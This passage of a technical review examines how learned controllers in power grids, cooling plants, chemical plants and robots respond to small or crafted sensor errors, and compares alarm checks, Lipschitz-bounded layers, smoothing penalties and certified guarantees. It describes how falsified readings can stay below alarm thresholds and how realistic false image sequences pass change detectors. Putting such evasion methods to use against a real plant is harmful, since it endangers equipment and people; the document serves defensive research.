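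They also found 4,310 pairs of signals with a significant correlation. When the check used a related signal to help predict each reading, an attacker who could alter only one of the two signals could change it less without triggering an alarm. The pair they tested had a correlation of 0.9996, so a straight-line prediction of one signal from the other has a typical error of about 2.8% of the predicted signal's standard deviation.

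This kind of check would be valuable for a learned policy that relies on small differences between two sensors that normally agree. It wouldn't help against an attacker who shifts both readings together.

### What a better controller can correct

In the simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues could change the controller as well as the check. The controller had to hold the grid's frequency at 60 hertz. They compared a proportional controller, whose command depends only on the current deviation from that target, with a proportional-integral controller, which also adds up past deviations and keeps adjusting until the reading returns to the target.

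In the first test, the attacker could falsify the command to the equipment but not the frequency reading. With the proportional controller, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz without triggering the alarm. With integral action, the deviation produced a growing correction that returned the frequency to 60 hertz. Before it returned, however, the deviation could be larger than under proportional control, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators.

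When the attacker falsified the frequency reading instead, the lasting effect was the same with both controllers. Integral action brings the reading, rather than the true frequency, to its target. If the sensor reads 0.1 hertz too high, the true frequency settles at 59.9 hertz, and the controller makes no further correction because the reading is 60 hertz.

A better controller can make up for a weak check only if it still receives a true measurement of the problem. Otherwise, a more accurate controller follows the false reading more closely. Khazraei and colleagues similarly found that fast convergence in learned controllers made false readings easier to hide.

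When the attacker in this simulation falsified commands, basing the check's predictions on a model that used both the controller's commands and the readings cut the largest undetected deviation to about a tenth of what it was with a model that used past readings alone.

### Learned controllers in buildings and data centres

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. A learned controller ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building on alternate days for three months each. Every five minutes, it read 50 values and chose 12 settings. It used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building.

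The sensors in these plants had sizeable errors. Some drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated them. In one case, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, and the controller learned to set a chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. A constant error present during training may therefore do no harm, but correcting it later could. If a technician fixed the chiller sensors, a setting of 47°F would deliver water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day.

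A set of rules, rather than the neural network, chose how many chillers to run, and a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Like the gap between the acid pump's limits, this restriction prevented rapid switching, but a single wrong switch could still last up to two hours. If the controller violated a constraint by more than the allowed amount, the conventional controller took over.

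Luo and colleagues tested the network's sensitivity to changes in its actions, but not to changes in its sensor readings. For example, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5°F and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected, because the predictions of early versions had not responded to the settings at all. Identical readings could lead to different commands in this system, because the controller took an exploratory action in 5% of decisions, or about 14 times a day, and chose from a partly random sample of possible settings. Any count of action flips caused by sensor errors would have to account for this randomness.

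*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in those data centres.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on past operating records and ran it for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. The policy used around 80 inputs to set the fans and water valves of up to 11 cooling units. Cooling energy fell by 14–21% relative to the servers' energy use, and the temperature stayed within its safety limit.

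The program averages each command with the previous four before sending it. A single wrong command therefore moves the equipment only a fifth as far as it otherwise would. With one reading every five minutes, a lasting error takes full effect after 20 minutes. The averaging doesn't change the policy itself, so a small sensor error can still change the network's output just as much. In a separate test room with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues varied the server load, the reward and the design of the algorithm, but not the accuracy of the sensors.

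Another approach corrects the policy's action before it reaches the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that combines this correction with imitation learning. The method greatly reduced temperature violations. A correction step that relies on the same readings as the policy would still be exposed to errors in those readings.

### Learned controllers in chemical and water plants

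The longest published record of a learned controller is from a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Yokogawa (2023), which developed the controller, announced that the plant had adopted it permanently after a field test of almost a year. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, the controller has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. It sets two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes, and over the first year it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

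ENEOS trained the controller in a simulator, then had operators review its recommendations for six months before giving it direct control. The plant kept its existing alarms and automatic shutdown devices, and added fixed limits on what the controller could do. The controller achieved its good record with these safeguards in place, so the record doesn't show how it would behave without the fixed limits.

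Water treatment plants have also begun to use learned control. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports that a project in one Canadian town pointed to a possible 13% reduction in chemical use. Amii's *From Research to Reality* lists three water and wastewater sites that use technology from the same company, RLCore. RLCore launched a commercial version in 2026 that leaves operators with manual control, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Such plants may be harder to monitor than the testbed's tank. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) describes the data from a working drinking-water plant as noisy and often incomplete, which makes prediction difficult.

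Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to regulate pH in an industrial algae reactor for eight days (*Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*). In simulation, the controller needed 54% less control effort than a conventional one. This suggests steadier commands, but the figure combines responses to sensor noise with responses to real changes in pH.

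### Why uneventful operation is weak evidence

None of these operating results measures how often an error smaller than the sensor noise changes the controller's action. Months of trouble-free running can't provide that measurement, because independent noise rarely produces coordinated errors across many sensors.

In the example with 100 sensors and a margin of four standard deviations, noise flips about 3 decisions in 100,000. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested made roughly 13,000 decisions in each building, and the one in the Chinese data centre made about 24,000 in 2,000 hours. If both controllers had the same margin at every step and the noise were independent from one reading to the next, noise would flip fewer than one decision per trial on average. In the example, however, a coordinated error smaller than the noise flips half of all decisions.

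Operators could measure this sensitivity without risk to the plant by adding small errors to recorded sensor readings, feeding them to a disconnected copy of the controller, and counting how often its action changes.

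## Experiments that compare sharp and smoothed policies

In simulation, researchers can measure how sensitive a controller is by repeating a run with one tiny change. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to make a two-legged figure walk, then tilted the figure's torso by an extra 0.0005 degrees at the start. The simulation had no randomness, so the tilt alone made the motion clearly different after 50 steps. The total reward also varied significantly with the starting angle. The experiment changed the figure's posture rather than a sensor reading, but a small false reading should have a similar effect because it slightly changes an action, which then changes the posture.

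### How small differences grow

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ / ‖x(0) − x̂(0)‖)

Here x and x̂ are the plant's states in the two runs, and the limit is taken as the initial difference goes to zero and the time t goes to infinity. The runs converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. The motion is chaotic if the runs separate but stay within a limited range of states.

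Young and Pugeault trained policies on seven standard tasks using SAC and TD3, which learn directly from experience, and Dreamer V3, which also learns a model of the plant. For every policy, they shifted 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the separation between the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every 10 steps to keep it small. With no controller acting, the exponent was zero in every task, so any growth came from the learned policies.

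In three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents, and the two runs converged. The Dreamer V3 policies were mildly chaotic in these tasks, although their rewards still converged. In four harder tasks with a walker or a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaotic motion and chaotic rewards. Dreamer V3's average exponent for walking was 0.16 per step. At that rate, a difference doubles about every four steps, so 0.0005 degrees would grow 3,200-fold to 1.6 degrees in 50 steps.

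Motion can diverge without a harmful action flip. Two walkers can be out of step and both walk well. Dreamer V3's highest exponent, 0.169, was for standing upright, a task in which it scored 973 out of 1,000. The exponent also describes vanishingly small differences, while a flip depends on how far the reading is from the boundary between two actions. A loop with a negative exponent can still do damage, because one wrong pump command can overflow a nearly full tank before the two runs converge.

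Real sensors are much less accurate than 0.0005 degrees, so ordinary noise would start this divergence in every run, and no alarm threshold could prevent it. The average reward over many runs already includes the effect of the divergence. Young and Pugeault are more concerned about the worst case. They suggest that an attacker could use repeated small errors to push a run towards the lowest rewards seen, but they did not test this.

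### Limiting the slope of each layer

A policy network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That function can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. The matrix can enlarge it by at most a factor equal to the matrix's largest singular value. Multiplying these factors across layers gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

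During training, spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. A multiplier then sets the bound L for the whole network.

This bound is usually loose, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. For example, if a difference grows by 70% of the maximum at each of four layers, the actual slope is 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the bound. The policy is then much flatter than the engineer specified, and may be too flat to control the plant well.

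Other layer designs lose less. A Cayley layer uses an orthogonal matrix, which leaves every length unchanged, and an almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer rescales the columns of a matrix to come close to this. A Sandwich layer limits two matrices and the function between them together:

g(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b)

Here φ is the simple function, b is a list of constants, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Under this condition the layer cannot enlarge a difference, although its individual matrices can. Multiplying both the input and the output of a stack of such layers by √L gives a policy with Lipschitz bound L.

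### A smoother pendulum controller

In their 2024 pendulum experiment, Barbara and colleagues compared ordinary networks with Sandwich networks of about the same size. They trained ten policies of each kind and tested them from 1,024 random starting states. The reward penalized the pendulum's angle from upright and its speed, but the penalty for full torque was only 0.001 per step. The reward therefore did almost nothing to discourage the sharp boundary across which the ordinary policy reverses its torque.

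The ordinary policy earned a reward of −153, and the policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned −157. Under crafted errors with an ℓ2 length of 0.11, the ordinary policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the smoother one kept it up with minor oscillations. A delay of 0.1 seconds in the readings also caused only the ordinary policy to fail. If the bound applies to torque in newton-metres, an error of 0.11 can change the smoother policy's torque by at most 0.44, which is less than the change of 2 needed to reverse full torque.

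Robustness to crafted errors and delays improved steadily as the bound shrank, until a bound of 3 harmed control. Barbara and colleagues think a network with a bound this small probably cannot switch torque abruptly enough to swing the pendulum up well.

An unstable plant also needs a strong enough response. As an illustration, suppose that a deviation x from upright grows by 20% per step without control, and the policy subtracts k times the reading. If the sensor has a constant error e, then

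x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − k(x(t) + e)

The policy's Lipschitz bound is k, so a lower k means a smoother policy. When k is between 0.2 and 2.2, a sensor error of e makes the pendulum settle at a distance of ke/(k − 0.2) from upright. This distance grows as the policy gets smoother, from 1.2e at k = 1.2 to 2e at k = 0.4 and 5e at k = 0.25. When k is below 0.2, the pendulum falls.

Barbara and colleagues did not express the attack size in units of sensor noise. If the entire error fell on an angle in radians, an attack of size 0.11 would be about 6 degrees. That is nearly 13σ for a sensor with a σ of half a degree, and an ordinary alarm would catch it. The experiment compares the two policies' sensitivity, but doesn't show that the ordinary policy fails under errors that would go undetected.

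### Layer types compared in Pong

The same researchers compared all four layer types in the video game Pong, where a score of 21 is a perfect win. They trained four policies per setting and measured the smallest error that made a policy lose on average. The table gives some of their results. The measured slope is the steepest that a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant is between it and the bound.

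| Layer type | Bound | Measured slope | Normal score | Random noise needed | Crafted ℓ2 error needed | Crafted ℓ∞ error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
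| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |

With slope bounds of 20 or less, spectral normalization and AOL never produced a winning policy. The Cayley policy with a bound of 10 had a slope closer to its bound than the corresponding Sandwich policy did, but it scored lower, and smaller sensor errors were enough to make it lose. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

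Smoothing helped much more against crafted errors than against random noise. The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 withstood crafted ℓ2 errors more than ten times as large as the ordinary policy could, but random noise less than twice as large.

A policy that picks the action with the highest score needs margins that are large relative to L, not just a small L. Dividing all the scores by ten makes L ten times smaller, but it shrinks the margins equally, so every flip happens at the same readings as before.

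*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) trains directly for the margin between the correct action's score and its nearest rival's. An ordinary network first learns the task, and the program records its actions. A second network, built with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, then learns to copy them. An additional loss term widens the margin until it reaches a chosen size. An error can then change the action only if it moves some reading by at least half the margin.

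### Penalizing different actions at nearby states

A training program can also smooth an ordinary network by penalizing sharp changes. One method, the locally Lipschitz continuous constraint (L2C2) from 2022, takes a state s and the state s′ that followed it and picks a random point s̃ near s, no further away in any reading than s′ is. It then penalizes the difference between the actions at s and s̃. A simplified version that several robotics groups use has the loss

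loss = L_π + λ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖²

where L_π is the ordinary training loss, π(s) is the action and λ sets the strength of the smoothing.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) found that the original method hardly smoothed policies, for three reasons. It was meant to give more weight to points close to s, but in a plant with many sensors at least one reading almost always moves by nearly the full distance, so most points get the minimum weight. Its measure of the difference between actions has a maximum, so the penalty has little effect where the actions differ most. The method also averages the penalty over all the points in a training batch, which leaves a few very steep places almost unpenalized.

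They corrected the weighting, chose a measure without a maximum, and replaced the average with

T ln Σ exp(wᵢ ℓᵢ / T)

where ℓᵢ is the difference in the policy's action probabilities at point i, wᵢ is its weight and T is the batch average of wᵢℓᵢ. A point at five times the average now counts about 55 times as much as a point at the average. This is useful against perturbations, since an attacker looks for the steepest places.

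The new version made actions smoother in all six combinations of three simulated tasks and two algorithms, and improved performance in five of them. On a fourth task, in which a four-legged "ant" earns reward for speed, stronger smoothing reduced performance.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that artificially generated points may not resemble real states. They count two states as similar if both could follow the same previous state. In their method, called ASAP, a second output of the network, p, predicts the next action from the previous state:

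loss = L_π + λ_S‖π(s_t) − p(s_{t−1})‖² + λ_P‖p(s_{t−1}) − π(s_t)‖² + λ_T L_T

The λ_S term adjusts only the policy, pulling its action towards the prediction, and the λ_P term adjusts only the predictor. L_T penalizes rapid back-and-forth changes in the action, measured by a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}, where a_t is the action at step t.

The table shows results for two simulated robots trained with the PPO algorithm. The fluctuation score is higher when commands oscillate more strongly or faster.

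| Method | Hopper reward | Hopper fluctuation | Walker reward | Walker fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,654 | 1.76 |
| Original L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,014 | 1.69 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 3,128 | 0.35 |

The differences in reward are uncertain because the standard deviations are around 1,000, but the drop in fluctuation is large. For a simulated robot arm, smoothing reduced the average error in reaching a target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average reward barely changed but its standard deviation doubled. Kwak and Hwang think smoothing restricted exploration, which kept the controller from learning the task well in some training runs.

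Both studies measured how smoothly the policies act in normal operation or under random noise, not how they respond to crafted errors. The penalties apply only near states that occurred in training, so small errors could still change the action sharply at other combinations of readings that an attacker creates. A bound built into the layers holds for every combination of readings.

### Training against perturbed readings

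At each step of adversarial training, the program searches for a sensor error, within a chosen size limit, that makes the current policy perform badly, then trains the policy to act well despite that error. Some versions use the policy's gradient to find this error, while others use a second reinforcement-learning agent as the attacker and alternate between training it and training the policy.

This method needs no special layers and can make the policy resistant to the errors that matter most for the task. But searching for those errors takes extra computation and more training data, and the policy is trained only on the errors that the search finds. Barbara and colleagues note that a new attack may still defeat the policy. In the experiments on illusory attacks, this training helped only slightly, even against ordinary attacks with the larger budget.

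### Penalizing divergence of the whole loop

The methods above smooth the policy. Young and Pugeault instead penalized the growth of differences in the loop formed by the policy and the plant. They used Dreamer V3's learned model of the plant, which includes some randomness, to predict three possible futures from the same starting state. If the futures spread apart, the loop is amplifying small differences. The extra loss is

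Σ [Var(S_t) + Var(H_t)]

where S_t contains the three predicted states at step t, H_t contains the model's internal memory in each case, and the sum covers 15 steps.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Pole balancing | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Pole swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
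| Standing | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walking | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Running (walker) | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Running (cheetah) | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, but it became negative in only one. The largest drop in reward was 8%, for the cheetah.

The researchers then added random noise to the readings in every task except the point mass. The penalty improved performance in four of these six tasks. In the standing task, where the exponent fell most, performance under noise was about the same with the penalty as without it. In the pole swing-up, the exponent rose but performance under noise improved. The exponent is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a policy loses when its sensors are noisy.

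### Resisting a switch between discrete actions

An engineer can add hysteresis to a discrete policy, so that it keeps its current action until another action's score is higher by a set amount. This margin works like the gap between the acid pump's two limits.

For the policy with 100 sensors and a margin of one standard deviation of the noise in s (the difference between the two actions' scores), noise flips 16% of decisions without hysteresis. If hysteresis requires the rival action to lead by two standard deviations before the controller switches, noise switches it away from the preferred action in 0.13% of decisions. A perturbation then has to move s by three standard deviations, instead of one, to cause a switch half the time. The directional test would detect the larger perturbation in 46% of samples and the smaller one in 2%.

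Hysteresis also makes mistakes last longer. After a wrong switch, the controller doesn't return to the better action until that action's measured lead reaches two standard deviations. If the true lead is one standard deviation, this takes about six readings on average, compared with just over one without hysteresis. Hysteresis can also keep the controller on a slightly worse action when the plant really has changed.

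A minimum holding time, like the two-hour limit on switching chillers, restricts how often the action can change, but a wrong action then lasts for the whole period. Averaging the readings taken during that period reduces the effect of a single false reading, but not of an error that persists across the readings.

### Trials on robots

A policy that performs well in simulation may be too sharp for real motors and sensors. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for a 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The unsmoothed policy followed speed commands slightly better than the smoothed ones in simulation, but on the real robot it vibrated and failed all three walking tests.

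Three kinds of smoothed policy did walk: one trained with a reward that penalized abrupt motion, one trained with a penalty on the policy's slope, and one that used spectral normalization. In the forward-walking test, the policy with spectral normalization was steadier but less accurate than the one with the slope penalty. Its changes in torque between steps averaged 7.4, compared with 16.3, and its squared error in following the speed command was 0.032, compared with 0.016.

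Shin and colleagues set the strength of spectral normalization by trial and error. With a multiplier of 1.0 on the last layer the robot was jittery, 0.2 worked best, and with 0.1 the policy failed to learn. This tuning may explain why spectral normalization did better here than in Pong, since choosing the multiplier by its results can compensate for a loose bound. Shin and colleagues also found that measurements in simulation did not reliably predict whether the real robot would vibrate.

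A robot with a smoothed policy can still move fast. In *TACO*, Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used spectral normalization to train a policy for a 0.46-kilogram quadrotor. The quadrotor flew circles with a radius of 1.2 metres at up to 5 metres per second, and made 14 flips in a row. They also rescaled each input and output of the network, which affects how strongly the policy responds to each reading. For example, if engineers divided every reading by its sensor's σ, a Lipschitz bound on the network would limit how much the action changes per σ of noise.

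Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their method on a four-legged robot. After full training, the smoothed policy followed speed commands about as accurately as the unsmoothed one while using less torque and energy. When sudden sideways commands came at twice the usual speed, the robot fell with the unsmoothed policy but stayed up with the smoothed one. The smoothed policy learned more slowly, though, and had a larger tracking error after 8,000 of the 20,000 training rounds.

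These trials included the noise and delays of real machines, but no crafted sensor errors.

### Larger changes that look plausible

One objection to smoothing is that it helps only against small errors. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues tested policies that read images from video games and a driving simulator. They used realistic-looking false images that changed what the scene contained, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing.

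The table shows the scores when every image was altered. SA-DQN is trained to choose similar actions for similar images, WocaR-DQN also estimates the worst possible reward, and CAR-DQN emphasizes the largest errors in its action scores during training. DP-DQN and DMBP use a generative model to reconstruct the true image before choosing an action.

| Policy | Pong | Freeway | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
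| Ordinary, true images | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary | −21.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

In Pong, every policy lost heavily. The three policies hardened by training did better than the ordinary one in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, but worse in the driving simulator. The comparison includes scores with true images only for the ordinary policy, so some of the hardened policies may have scored lower than it even with those images.

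Sun and colleagues also compared types of error in Freeway, using the DP-DQN policy to measure the damage. They ran two detectors that measure how much each image differs from the one before. The first raises an alarm after three unusually large differences in a row, and the second, a CUSUM, adds up smaller differences.

| Change to the images | Actions changed | Score | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
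| Crafted error of 1/255 per pixel | 3.5% | 30.0 | Neither |
| Crafted error of 15/255 per pixel | 3.2% | 29.0 | Both |
| Rotation by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 | Neither |
| Realistic change to the current scene | 22.8% | 21.8 | Neither |
| Realistic but false sequence of scenes | 51.4% | 10.6 | Neither |

The crafted errors in the first two rows come from one standard method. Both detectors missed errors from a second method at 1/255 and caught those from a third. The rotation changed more actions than the realistic change to the current scene but did less harm, so the number of changed actions was again a poor measure of harm. Another detector, which looks for computer-generated images, recognized over 95% of ordinary generated images but less than 5% of the false images.

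The two main detectors check only how much the picture changes from one moment to the next, so a false sequence that moves like a real one passes, as does a constant rotation. Neither detector predicts what the next image should show given the controller's actions. The study does not report their false-alarm rates. A better check might detect a pedestrian disappearing between two images. Sun and colleagues point out that a single true image would reveal the false sequence.

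The objection holds for errors of this kind, since a policy smooth enough to ignore the pedestrian's disappearance would also ignore real pedestrians. But the hardened policy coped well with the smallest crafted errors, including some that both detectors missed. An attacker had to change the scene itself to do serious damage. That may be harder in a plant whose sensors measure related quantities, because a false tank level, for example, would also have to agree with the measured flows.

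## Mathematical guarantees that combine an alarm threshold with a bound on the policy

A consistency check limits how wrong a reading can be without triggering an alarm, and a Lipschitz bound on the policy limits how far the action can move per unit of error in the reading. Multiplying the two limits bounds how far an undetected error can move the action, which neither limit does alone.

### The joint condition

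Suppose that every error longer than e triggers the alarm, and that the policy has a Lipschitz bound L in the same units. If x is the list of true readings and δ is an error that passes the check, then

‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ L·e

If the plant tolerates a change of up to A in the action, the alarm check and the policy are adequate together when L·e ≤ A, where L is the policy's steepest slope and e is the largest sensor error that raises no alarm. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because most readings fall where the policy is less steep.

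Both e and L have minimum values. Noise and the tolerable number of false alarms set the minimum e. The task sets the minimum L, below which the policy reacts too weakly to control the plant. If the product of these minimums exceeds A, no choice of threshold and smoothness meets the condition, and the engineer needs quieter sensors, better predictions or a more tolerant plant.

The value of e also depends on what the check tests. In the 100-sensor example, a chi-squared alarm with a threshold of 149.4 passes only residuals shorter than √149.4 σ, or 12.2σ. A residual that passes can therefore lower the score difference by up to 12.2σ‖w‖. The directional test limits that drop to 3.09σ‖w‖ at the same false-alarm rate. For the same tolerance, a check designed around the policy therefore permits a policy about four times as steep.

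### The pendulum figures

In the pendulum experiment by Barbara and colleagues, a bound of 4 and an error of 0.11 limit the change in torque to 0.44. A full reversal is a change of 2, which would need an error of at least 0.5. Smaller action flips remain possible, such as a torque of 0.3 becoming −0.14.

This multiplication is valid only if the bound and the error use the same scale. In the paper's equations, the error is added directly to the input of the function that the bound covers, so the scales match. But the paper gives no units for the readings, and training programs often rescale readings before the network receives them. If such a step doubled every reading after the error was added, the limit would be 0.88 instead of 0.44. A full reversal would be possible only if the step multiplied readings by at least about 4.5.

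The next example adds an alarm. Suppose an attacker can replace only the angle reading, which has a σ of half a degree, and the check predicts the angle exactly. The sensor gives 20 readings a second, the policy reads the angle in radians, and the plant tolerates a torque change of 0.2.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Largest undetected error (radians) | Largest torque change with L = 4 | Largest L that keeps the change within 0.2 |
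|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | one every 19 seconds | 0.026 | 0.10 | 7.6 |
| 4σ | about 110 a day | 0.035 | 0.14 | 5.7 |
| 5σ | one a day | 0.044 | 0.17 | 4.6 |
| 6σ | one every 10 months | 0.052 | 0.21 | 3.8 |

A higher alarm threshold therefore requires a smoother policy. In the experiment, a bound of 4 allowed good control but a bound of 3 did not, so a threshold of 5σ leaves a small margin. If the sensor were twice as noisy, every value in the last column would halve. Only the 3σ alarm would then permit an L above 3, and it would give operators a false alarm every 19 seconds.

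### Policies that pick the highest score

A policy that switches between actions by picking the highest score always has boundaries where two scores tie and an arbitrarily small error can flip the action. Noise keeps e, the largest error that triggers no alarm, above zero, so no alarm can catch every error that flips the action. A guarantee for such a policy can't rely on a Lipschitz bound, because the action has no finite one.

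A guarantee can cover only the states where the best action's score exceeds the next best by a large margin. If each score has a Lipschitz bound L, and e is the largest sensor error that doesn't trigger the alarm, the action cannot change wherever the margin exceeds 2L·e. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, measured how often such a guarantee holds in four Atari games. They trained policies with a penalty on small margins, then calculated bounds on the scores for every image within 1/255 per pixel of the true one. No error of that size could change any action in Pong or Freeway. The guarantee covered 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, compared with none for ordinary policies.

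A policy without a guarantee can still withstand attacks. One RoadRunner policy scored about 44,700 under the strongest attack and 44,600 without one. Another policy, which had no guaranteed actions, won Pong 21–0 under attack. Later work, such as the 2023 method that trains for wide margins, builds the bound into the network instead of calculating it afterwards.

A guarantee can also concern how much time the plant spends near a boundary. Suppose its distance from the nearest boundary is uniformly distributed between 0 and 50σ. Errors of up to 7σ could then flip at most 14% of decisions, and a check that halved the undetected error would halve that share. But flips change where the plant goes next, so an attacked plant may spend more time near boundaries than a normal one. The harm from a flip also depends on when it happens. In Pong, a wrong move does little harm while the ball is far away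 but may lose a point when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

The remaining option is to randomize, so that the probabilities of the actions change gradually even though the actions don't. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an attacker can report any state as any other. The best ordinary policy gets a return of 100 without an attack and 0 with one. A policy that chooses between its two actions by coin toss gets 50 in both cases, because false readings have no effect on it. They also prove that under the strongest attack there may be no policy that is best in every state.

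### Averaging over added noise

Randomized smoothing turns any policy, however jagged, into one with a guaranteed radius. The controller adds artificial bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σₛ to many copies of the readings, runs the policy on each copy and takes the most common action. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for two actions this choice cannot change under any error shorter than

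R = σₛΦ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability that the original policy picks the preferred action under the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof uses the fact that, among policies with the same p, the easiest to flip with a given error δ is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that policy, the error lowers the probability of the preferred action from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σₛ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. The probability falls no lower for any other policy with the same p. The radius can't be improved without knowing more about the policy, because for any longer error, some policy with the same p flips.

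Natural sensor noise has a similar effect without any averaging. In the 100-sensor example, noise leaves the action unchanged with probability 0.99997. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99997) is about 4, an error must be at least 4σ long to flip half the decisions, and the aligned perturbation of 4σ is just long enough. The same bound holds for any two-action policy, linear or not, at any state where noise flips the action only 0.003% of the time.

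But the chi-squared alarm still misses many errors longer than 4σ. An added error of 7σ raises the average of the statistic by 7², from 100 to 149, which triggers the alarm only about half the time. An error must be about 9.3σ long to be detected in 95% of samples. Extending the radius to 7σ at the same p requires smoothing noise of about 1.75σ. The table shows other combinations. For each, it gives the minimum number of simulated copies needed to establish p with 99.9% confidence, assuming the policy chooses the same action on all of them.

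| Probability of the preferred action, p | Smoothing noise needed for a radius of 7σ | Fewest copies per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.5σ | 66 |
| 0.99 | 3.0σ | 690 |
| 0.999 | 2.3σ | 6,900 |
| 0.99997 | 1.75σ | 230,000 |

The engineer can choose σₛ but not p, which usually falls as σₛ grows. For the linear policy in the example, smoothing noise of 1.75σ lowers p from 0.99997 to 0.989, and the radius is still 4σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing never changes the decisions of a linear classifier. Smoothing can remove thin spikes and pockets from a jagged boundary, but it can't add margin where the whole region is narrow.

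The noise used for smoothing also hides useful information. On the image collection ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a classifier that labelled 67% correctly without attack. For a radius of 3, the guarantee covered 12% of images, and accuracy without attack fell to 44%. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar loss in control, where smoothing with noise of 0.10 lowered every tested policy's success rate without attack to about 65%. The researchers therefore deploy unsmoothed policies, which the certificate doesn't cover.

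### Bounds on lost reward

A limit on the change in action doesn't directly limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the damage in 2020. Let V be a policy's expected return without errors and Ṽ its return under the worst allowed errors. Then in every state

V − Ṽ ≤ α · TV_max, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

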